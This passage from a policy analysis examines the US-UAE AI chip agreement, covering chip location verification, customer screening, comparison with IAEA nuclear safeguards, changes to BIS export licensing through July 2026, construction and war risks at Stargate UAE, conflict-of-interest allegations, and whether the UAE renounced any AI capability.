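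Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer in Abu Dhabi sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A round trip to Beijing would take at least 60 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby unless someone has copied its secret key.

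In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build a system that would verify the location of its American chips and continuously report who controls and uses them. The plan also includes cryptographic tracking of the chips' work, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. G42 did not commit to this or any other particular method.

### Remote use by barred customers

Customers can use chips in Abu Dhabi remotely. A Chinese military laboratory could set up a company in a third country, or find a reseller willing to act for it, pass the cloud provider's identity check and rent several thousand chips. Engineers in China could then log in, train a model and download it as a file of numbers that they can run on other machines. An inspector who counted the chips afterward would find none missing.

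Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, subject to sanctions checks and bans on certain uses. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would bring such remote access under export controls. Reserving the campus for approved providers, with checks on their customers, therefore adds an important safeguard to ordinary export law, as long as the providers do not resell capacity carelessly.

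To catch a barred customer, a provider has to find out who owns the customer, who pays its bills and where its users log in, though users can disguise their location by connecting through another country. Cloud logs record which account used which chips, when and for how long, but usually not what the customer was computing. Large training runs are harder to hide because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. G42 monitors computing levels at its data centres for signs that a customer is building a model large enough to raise security concerns, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The company also screens customers and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites.

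Customer checks can be difficult even for a leading American company. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not reliably establish the nationality of everyone who used the models through its programming interface, so it switched them off for all customers, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. A cloud provider in Abu Dhabi would face the same problem with resellers and shell companies, because several contracts may separate it from the real users.

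### Who does the checking

According to the Federal Register, BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Such officers visit buyers to check that goods have arrived and that the stated user has them. These visits depend on Emirati cooperation because American officials have no general right to enter buildings in another country. An officer can check a sample of serial numbers but cannot follow thousands of cloud accounts.

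Companies therefore do most of the daily checking. Nvidia inspects some large customers, and cloud operators screen their own users. G42 would run its new tracking system itself and let American officials see the results. The US government sometimes brings in outside firms too. The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as an independent security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university.

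The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* applies the nuclear term "gold standard" to the AI deal, and G42 uses it for the secure computing environment that houses its American chips. But the nuclear and AI inspection systems have little in common.

| | Nuclear material in the UAE | American AI chips in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | The IAEA, an international agency | BIS, chip sellers and the operators themselves |
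| Legal basis | A safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, both public | US export regulations, plus licence conditions and commitments that are mostly secret |
| What inspectors look for | Missing nuclear material and undeclared activities | Missing chips and barred users |
| Public reporting | A yearly statement of the agency's conclusions | No regular report |
| Who decides on a violation | The IAEA's 35-country board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council | The US government |

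Under its safeguards agreement, the UAE must declare and account for its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check the accounts against what they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This works well because a fuel assembly has to be moved before a weapons programme can use it. A weapons programme can use a chip without moving it, so chip inspectors have to monitor the users as well as the hardware.

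The agency also publishes thresholds, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium. No official has announced how many missing chips, or how many hours of use by a barred customer, would count as a serious breach of the AI deal. The threshold could reasonably be much higher than zero, because even a few thousand missing chips would add little to what China already has. One advantage of the AI arrangement is therefore that chip inspectors can tolerate small errors that nuclear inspectors cannot.

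The greater weakness of the AI deal's conditions is that the United States is the seller, the inspector and the judge. The IAEA keeps most of its findings on individual countries confidential, but its board includes governments with opposing interests, so a government friendly to the inspected country cannot quietly suppress a serious discrepancy. If BIS found that G42 had given a barred customer access, it could punish the company, settle the matter privately or do nothing, and outsiders might never learn which. The UAE is also exposed, because it has no neutral body to clear it if the United States accuses it unfairly.

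### The case that the conditions are adequate

Defenders of the deal argue first that the hardware is large and easy to inspect. Sacks called diversion a legitimate worry but said a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify" could easily deal with it. The UAE also has strong reasons to follow the rules, since after a proven leak it could lose the future chips the whole campus depends on.

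G42's defenders can also point to its precautions. Semafor reported that the company had built its data centres with hardware made only in Western countries, and had separated the computing network from cameras, cooling and other systems that a hacker might use to get in. When the CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 shares with Microsoft, representatives of both companies said its controls matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but they were less sure that commercial standards in either country would stop a determined state.

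The new tracking system would go further. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). Helberg also called it a pilot that G42 had taken on voluntarily. That is to G42's credit, but because the pilot is not a condition, the company would not obviously break any rule if it ran the system badly or gave it up.

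Alvarez & Marsal makes the strongest claim, that G42's system and the Saudi supercomputer show strict verification already works without slowing anyone down. The firm discloses that its authors helped design G42's secure environment while working elsewhere, and that it has an interest in more such work. Its evidence for G42 is also weak. It credits the system with two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42, but both appeared before G42 announced its tracking plan in February 2026. Jais 2 came out in December 2025, and Microsoft was already describing Med42 in April 2024. Even if the dates fit, a good Arabic language model would show that the chips work, not that nobody else has used them.

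A better argument for selling is that some Emirati customers would otherwise buy from Huawei, and American officials would then have no inspections or logs. Alvarez & Marsal note that Huawei extended an AI cloud service to the UAE in April 2026. The United States has also relaxed its controls on China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to review licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Smugglers have less reason to take an H200 out of Abu Dhabi if a Chinese company may be able to buy one openly, though the newer and stronger chips intended for the campus remain worth stealing.

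### The fear of leakage

Critics doubt the UAE's intentions as well as its security measures. Four days after the campus announcement, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and seven colleagues asked the administration for safeguards against technology passing to Russia and China. Others doubt that Washington would enforce the conditions. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee compiled a timeline in which the repeal of Biden's chip rule comes shortly after a $2 billion deal involving World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also heads. The order of events does not prove that one caused the other, but it is a fair reason to want an inspector other than the US government.

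The most damaging allegation against G42 concerns events before the deal. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had passed to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary of the report. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the company may not have broken any law.

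The think tank FDD called the report unconfirmed but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licences (FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025)). That would be a drastic response to an unproven report about events before G42's break with Huawei. The report does show a gap in the conditions, however, because neither counting racks nor the location checks now planned for chips would have detected a transfer of software or expertise.

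There is much less evidence that chips have leaked from the UAE. In February 2025 a single unnamed source told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, as KSL reported. The claim does not identify a company. G42 does not appear in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, which covers nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

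The strongest evidence of chip diversion points to Southeast Asia. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, described trade networks in the region as a likely route for restricted Nvidia chips. The same month, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Anyone with access to customs data could run the same comparison for the UAE every year without permission from G42 or either government.

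The clean record is only mildly reassuring, because most of the chips in the UAE have not been there long and Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diverted computing power. The record also covers only the physical movement of hardware. Remote use is a harder problem, and it has no comparable list of cases, partly because so much of it is legal.

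Large-scale theft of chips from the American-run part of the campus looks unlikely, because too many people would have to fail to notice it. The use of G42's own clusters by barred customers is a more serious risk, and there the conditions depend most on G42's good faith. The conditions have also had less legal backing since July 2026, when G42 became able to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS can no longer write conditions into a licence for each sale, although its general bans on certain users and uses still apply.

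## Chip licences, deliveries and the building of the campus

Access to American AI chips has three separate stages: permission to buy them, delivery, and operation in a data centre. Permission does not mean that any chips have arrived, and delivered chips are useless until there is a data centre to run them.

The nuclear programme moved through these stages slowly, but its progress was easy to follow. Its first reactor began producing power eleven years after the 123 agreement. The AI deal is harder to follow because American chip licensing rules changed several times in three years and nobody has published the number of chips delivered.

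### The 2023 licence requirement and the diffusion rule

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the UAE, because it feared that Chinese buyers would get chips through them. BIS used existing country groups to set the requirement, and the UAE was covered because it was in Group D:4, which BIS had drawn up to control missile technology.

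The 2023 requirement did not limit how many chips BIS could approve. The Biden administration added limits in January 2025, in its last days, with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, some countries could receive unlimited chips, "countries of concern" could receive none, and the UAE was in the middle tier, where numbers were capped. The basic cap for a middle-tier country was the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, although companies that met American security standards could ship more.

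The caps never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May, as Trump began his Gulf tour, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. A month earlier Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, had urged the administration to be wary of the UAE courting it for more chips.

The 2023 licence requirement still applied after the caps were rescinded, so every advanced chip intended for the campus needed a licence when Trump and Sheikh Mohamed attended its unveiling two days later. BIS also left part of the diffusion rule in its regulations but stopped enforcing it, so the licence requirement still formally applies worldwide.

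### The wait after May 2025

The reported 500,000 chips a year was a ceiling in a preliminary agreement, not an order or a licence. Senate Banking Democrats describe a five-year plan, which would bring the total to 2.5 million chips, with a fifth of each year's supply going to G42.

G42 got no licence for months after the announcement. Middle East Eye, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that US officials were holding up the sale because they worried that China could gain access to the technology. They were also debating whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon. Selling to American companies in the UAE was easier to defend, because those companies would control the chips.

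The UAE's investment pledges were another cause of delay. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil them, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The matching investments had looked like a parallel promise in May, but by the autumn American officials were treating them as a precondition.

American companies got approvals before G42. Microsoft said that the licences it received in September 2025 covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It said it had already brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE under Biden. Microsoft planned to use the new licences to ship the newer GB300, which is roughly 8 to 12 times as fast as an A100, depending on the type of calculation. The licences therefore covered about 5,000 to 8,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department has not published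 figures for other American companies.

On 19 November 2025, the United States approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42. It approved the same number that day for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, hours after a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). This put the two rival countries on equal terms for the moment, although the UAE had no equal-treatment clause for chips.

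The approval covered far fewer chips than either company had hoped for. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 over three years. The Commerce Department also imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

Chip deliveries still lagged well behind the licences. Just Security reported that by July 2026, fourteen months after the campus announcement, only a "first batch" had reached G42. The size of that batch is not public.

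### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with standing permission for a short list of recipients. It moved the UAE out of Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and into Group A:5, which includes America's closest allies.

Moving the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gives it an ally's status in the export regulations, would normally have ended the chip licence requirement. BIS applies the requirement to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but not to those that are also in A:5. It kept the requirement for the UAE by adding the country to the regulation by name. Under the Federal Register text, a chip shipment to the UAE still needs a licence unless the final recipient and all the end users are approved entities.

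An approved entity may also receive other sensitive goods under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). These include some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for oil and gas production. The list of approved entities has three parts.

| Approved entities | Advanced AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Automatic expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
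| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

G42 and Core42 will lose their place in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The deadline is tied to a plan for G42 to become an American company.

The government category excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors. So the telecommunications company e&, which works with Huawei, and ENEC, which owns the Barakah reactors, still need licences for advanced chips. BIS mentions civil nuclear power as one use of goods available under STA, but ENEC would have to apply for approval before receiving any that way.

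Any company can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help to review export licences, have no formal role. A decision could therefore be quick, and an official who objected would have fewer chances to stop it.

MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's investment fund, is not on the list, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. MGX still needs a licence each time, and the statement does not oblige BIS to grant one. Still, regulators rarely announce in a published rule that they expect to favour a named foreign company.

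Lawyers have described the change as more limited than critics have. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, stressed that the rule widens access to exceptions and does not abolish licensing. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to confirm that every recipient is on the list and to keep checking for sanctions and prohibited uses. Just Security wrote that G42 had gained "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. The lawyers are right about the Emirati economy as a whole, since most companies there gained nothing automatically. Just Security is closer to the truth about G42, which until the deadline can order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it.

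Few licensing decisions had been controlling all this trade. BIS estimated that the rule would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. A single application can cover chips worth a billion dollars or more.

### Why BIS changed the rule

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's investments in the United States, its export controls and its status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024. It also wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

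The published terms of the May 2025 framework did not include help in a war. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* summarised a Wall Street Journal account in which Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials went directly to the White House after the war began. They pointed to India, which had won better access to American technology after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. If this account is right, the UAE got more from a few months of wartime help than from a year of talks about safeguards and investment.

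India was an imperfect precedent because it had joined three of the four main international export control groups, while the UAE belongs to none. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 5 August that the UAE was the only country in Group A:5 outside all four. In the letter, which the committee published, she also cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff who had warned that China might obtain the technology.

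The change put the UAE ahead of Saudi Arabia on chips, eight months after the two had received identical approvals. Just Security doubted that the lead could last, since Saudi Arabia and Israel would want the same status. The UAE now has better American terms than Saudi Arabia for AI chips, but it will have worse ones for enrichment once the Saudi nuclear agreement takes effect.

### Chips and megawatts

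Reports about the campus sometimes count chips and sometimes count electricity. Lennart Heim's estimate of 2.5 million Nvidia B200s for 5 gigawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip, makes it possible to convert one into the other. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would serve about 100,000 chips:

200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 100,000 chips

The reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year would use a gigawatt of new capacity each year, enough to fill the five-gigawatt campus in five years.

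Two kilowatts per chip is probably too low for the GB300s Nvidia is now supplying. Just Security equated 35,000 of them with a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.9 kilowatts each. Hancock reported that Humain announced a project in October 2026 with about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip, though some of that capacity may be spare. At 3 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts would power about 67,000 chips, and the whole campus about 1.7 million.

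| | Chips | Power at 2 kW each | Power at 3 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ceiling, five years | 2,500,000 | 5,000 MW | 7,500 MW |
| Reported ceiling, one year | 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| G42's reported share, one year | 100,000 | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| Approved for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 70 MW | 105 MW |

G42's 35,000 chips would fill between a third and a half of the first 200 megawatts if it installed them all there. The approvals with published numbers, which cover these chips and the GB300s for Microsoft's own use, total less than a tenth of the reported annual ceiling. The total for 2025 was higher if other American companies also received licences, but nobody outside the government and the companies can tell by how much.

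By these numbers, G42 was also far from being able to train leading models on its own hardware. The Carnegie Endowment put the threshold at about 400,000 H100s over two years. A GB300 is roughly equivalent to two and a half H100s in ordinary training, so the chips approved for G42 were equivalent to fewer than 90,000 H100s. Two full years of its reported share would have equalled about 500,000, above the threshold.

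Since July 2026, licence approvals have been a poor guide to the number of chips imported. OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and G42 can all import chips without a licence, so there will be no licence totals for them that could be compared with the ceiling, and no total has been published for chips delivered since July. It is unclear whether the ceiling still exists, because the BIS rule does not mention one.

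Nvidia must also be willing to sell the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had his own relationships with Gulf leaders, stepped down in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts, probably while paying closer attention to how customers use the chips. Members of Congress have used the upheaval to press for several bills that would tighten chip controls.

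### The campus in December 2026

No part of the campus is publicly known to be running. The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026 but had not announced its opening by 5 December.

The target date has at least stayed the same. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave the date as 2026. On 17 November, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release carried by IT Business Net, stated that the 200 megawatts were "supposed to be live this year". The partners could still meet the deadline, and they might switch on some of the chips before announcing it.

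There is good evidence that construction is under way. Satellite images suggested in July that work was moving forward, according to Just Security, and G42 told Reuters in September that the project was progressing as planned. If the 200 megawatts open on time, they will provide a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4 per cent of the whole campus's. Stargate UAE is expected to cost $30 billion in all.

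The other 96 per cent may not be built on the single site of 26 square kilometres originally planned. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, The Straits Times reported. Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors against drones and missiles. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the work, but two of its sources expected the first phase to continue with only modest changes.

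Spreading out the sites would make it harder for an attacker to disable everything at once. It would also make the security conditions harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more buildings, staff and deliveries to check.

Electricity is another limit on the later phases. At full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This fits the figures for Barakah, whose four reactors produce about 40 terawatt-hours a year and meet a quarter of the country's needs. Running all year at five gigawatts, the completed campus would use nearly 44 terawatt-hours, slightly more than Barakah produces. Barakah's output already goes to homes and businesses, so the UAE will have to build a great deal of new capacity. The reactors took more than a decade from contract to full operation.

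### War damage to data centres

Data centres were among the first targets when Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

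Amazon's losses show most clearly why permission, delivery and operation need to be counted separately. Amazon had working data centres in the UAE before the war, and in July it became an approved entity that could import any number of chips. Neither helped customers whose servers were offline, and they were still waiting six months after the March attacks. Barakah, by contrast, lost its outside power to a drone in May and got it back the next day.

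In April Iran's armed forces also threatened the campus itself, releasing a video with a map of the supposed site of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. The location puts the country's most valuable computers close to a target that Iran already wants to hit, though in 2025 it may have seemed an advantage because the American troops appeared to offer protection.

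There is no public report of damage to the campus, but the war has almost certainly slowed the work by disrupting ports and raising the price of materials and insurance. Just Security's contributors, two of whom had published a model of data centre costs, estimated that before the war it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with about 24 in the United States. They assumed a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. Under these assumptions a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

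On a $30 billion cluster, insurance at that rate would cost $150 million a year. Stargate UAE's owners could afford this, and the six-month delay is probably the greater loss, because the chips lose value quickly as newer models appear. The war has thus weakened the UAE's main commercial attraction, which was how fast it could build. Even if the American government lifted the licence requirement, chips in the Gulf would still be at risk.

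### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Critics explain the chip decisions differently, by pointing to an investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, investors linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of the company for a reported $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later.

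The Trump family's entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East, at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, the chief executive and general counsel of G42, the company asking for chips, joined the board of World Liberty, which the president's family partly owned.

In June 2026, Senate Banking Democrats published a report by Senator Warren that lists ten decisions since the World Liberty investment that benefited the UAE or its partners, including the end of the diffusion rule and the approval of G42's 35,000 chips. When BIS released the July rule, Warren called it a "corrupt deal" and demanded testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). Warren put Trump's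 own gain from the investment at $263 million.

The administration denies any connection. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were "no conflicts of interest", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). White House counsel David Warrington said Trump had no involvement in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, and Witkoff took no part in official matters that could affect his own finances. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but not involved in them. A World Liberty spokesman called the alleged link to the chip decisions "100% false".

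The timing is less damning than Warren suggests. After the investment, G42 waited ten months for its first licence and then got about a third of the chips it wanted for one year. Officials told to repay a favour would presumably have moved faster. The end of the diffusion rule also helped many countries that had bought nothing from the Trump family, and Nvidia had lobbied against the rule. By July 2026 the war had given the administration a public reason to reward the UAE.

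The July rule is harder to defend than the 2025 approvals. If Politico's report is correct, political appointees set aside warnings from career staff to give standing permission to one company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon and a promise of favourable treatment to another. The UAE's help in the war could explain a better status for the country and its armed forces, but not why the rule includes a separate sentence about MGX, an investment fund.

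No public document shows that anybody traded chips for the investment. But a conflict of interest does not require a bribe, so the administration's answer does not settle the complaint. A trust run by Trump's children may keep him out of daily business, but he still benefits when the company does well. The financial disclosure he filed in 2025 included $57.3 million from World Liberty's token sales. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of the investment in late November. Democrats will control the committees of both chambers from January, so they will be able to demand documents and testimony that Warren could previously only request.

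## Whether the UAE gave up any AI capability

The AI deal is a second version of the nuclear one only if some part of AI corresponds to enrichment, the UAE could have acquired it, and the UAE promised to do without it. The nuclear deal met all three conditions, since enrichment is a distinct industrial process, the NPT left the UAE free to develop it with foreign help, and Article 7 of the 2009 agreement forbids it.

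Emirati officials have drawn the comparison more loosely. On its page about the AI partnership, the UAE Embassy lists the nuclear agreement under "Track Record of Trust", alongside an American customs facility in Abu Dhabi. The nuclear record suggests that the UAE follows rules on American technology, but a country can follow such rules without giving up a capability. The UAE might have given up any of five AI capabilities: making advanced chips, training large models, buying Chinese hardware, controlling the computing on its soil, and owning its leading AI company.

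### Looking for a counterpart to enrichment

Uranium enrichment is convenient to trade away because a country can run reactors without it and negotiators can define it precisely. The nearest equivalent in AI is training the largest models. A country can use AI without training its own models, and the largest training runs need so many chips that they are hard to hide.

Proposals to adapt nuclear controls to AI have mostly focused on chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) drew on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing away from states that refused to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. It would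 restrict non-members' access to the best chips, and an international agency would develop safeguards and monitor compliance.

Neither plan looks much like the Emirati deal. O'Keefe's plan would require the United States to regulate its own AI companies, whereas the published terms of the May 2025 framework put no limits on American AI development. O'Keefe also warned that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received.

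A proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is closer to the nuclear bargain. It recommended giving partner countries access to useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" (CNAS, 2025). Those countries would then have less reason to want their own advanced computing hardware, just as the UAE gets reactor fuel without having its own centrifuges.

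But under the AI deal the United States exports the chips themselves. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like nuclear fuel in that its owner can use it to train one model after another, whereas a fuel assembly produces heat for up to six years and is then waste. The American-run part of the campus therefore resembles the "black box" enrichment plant reported for Saudi Arabia. G42's own clusters have no nuclear counterpart, because the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

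*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear experience. It found that critics of nuclear models for AI usually object that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. O'Keefe concedes the point, calling the comparison between chips and highly enriched uranium imperfect because chips have many more harmless uses. The UAE could renounce enrichment and lose only one way of making fuel, but renouncing advanced chips would have been a far greater sacrifice because it would have affected its banks, hospitals and oil company.

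Models are also easy to copy, so a country that had promised not to train a powerful model could download one. A year before the deal, Ambassador Al Otaiba (2024) wrote in *AI's Future Is Being Forged by the US and the UAE* that AI can spread "far beyond the checks and boundaries of the physical world". Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, favoured inspecting chips partly because algorithms and data are harder to track. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that even if leading developers kept their methods secret, outsiders could learn from open-source work, which is perhaps several months behind.

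The lack of a treaty is a more serious problem for the analogy, because no agreement defines which AI activity would be forbidden. AI has no threshold comparable to the 20 per cent line between low and high enriched uranium, and the right threshold would depend on what Washington feared. The Carnegie Endowment considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk if the aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. But it noted that this many chips would be enough for "nuclear weapons modeling" and sophisticated intelligence analysis.

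Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that it is useful to find out which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that no such shared interest exists yet for AI. That would explain why the United States has made bilateral deals instead. The first premise is only partly true, because large-scale training resembles enrichment but nobody has defined it well enough to write an Article 7 for AI.

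### Making advanced chips

The UAE has never been able to make advanced AI chips. O'Keefe reported that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 90 per cent of them, and that its only major competitors were Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three companies need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. A country starting from nothing would need ASML's machines, export permission, and thousands of experienced engineers.

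The UAE has owned part of the chip industry for years. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, helped build up GlobalFoundries, which the UAE Embassy describes as the world's third-largest chipmaker and a manufacturer of classified chips for the US military. But GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, and its factories are in the United States, Europe and Singapore. TSMC and Samsung reportedly discussed building factories in the UAE in 2024, so the ambition to make chips there had some basis, but the country was still far from being able to do it.

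The UAE also did not promise to stay out of chipmaking, and none of the published terms restricts chip factories. The July 2026 rule makes one part of the industry easier to enter. According to the Federal Register, the licence exception for approved entities covers some equipment for semiconductor packaging, the late stage of production in which finished chips are mounted and connected.

### The models the UAE builds

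The UAE trained large models before the deal and has continued since. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 series, and G42 works with MBZUAI and Cerebras, a Californian chip company, on the Arabic-language Jais models. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

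| Model | Developer | Released | Largest version | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion parameters | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, rented from Amazon |
| Falcon-H1 | TII | May 2025 | 34 billion | Nvidia H100s |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Runs on Cerebras processors |
| Jais 2 | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras | December 2025 | 70 billion | Cerebras processors |

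All of these chips are American designs. K2 Think also relied on China, because its developers started from Qwen, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion parameters and uses the university's own base model. A developer that starts from its own base model knows what went into it and does not depend on another company to keep releasing new models.

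Falcon 180B was the largest openly available model when it came out. As of December 2026, no Emirati model holds a comparable position. The strongest models are American, and the strongest downloadable ones are Chinese. TII's later Falcon models are much smaller, which makes them cheaper to run but suggests that the institute has stopped trying to match the leaders on scale.

Lack of chips is one reason, and the deal should help with it. Training Falcon 180B took about 7 million hours of A100 time, or at least ten weeks on 4,096 chips. The GB300s that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 are at least eight times as fast. If software used them equally well, 35,000 of them could do the same work in about a day:

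7,000,000 hours ÷ 8 ÷ 35,000 chips = 25 hours

This would not put G42 level with the leading American companies, which train on far more chips, but it would be a large gain in capability for a country said to have traded capability away. Some American officials expected a much larger gain. According to Just Security, an unnamed member of the administration said the deal could put "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" in the UAE instead of the United States.

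No published term prevents Emirati organisations from training models of any size. The conditions on G42's first chips are secret and could include a limit, but chips that G42 has ordered since July 2026 need no licence, so BIS cannot use licence conditions to limit training on them. G42 also wants to keep using other developers' models. In July it joined an alliance for open AI that Nvidia had started, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). G42 could run strong open models on its own machines without needing the developers' continued permission.

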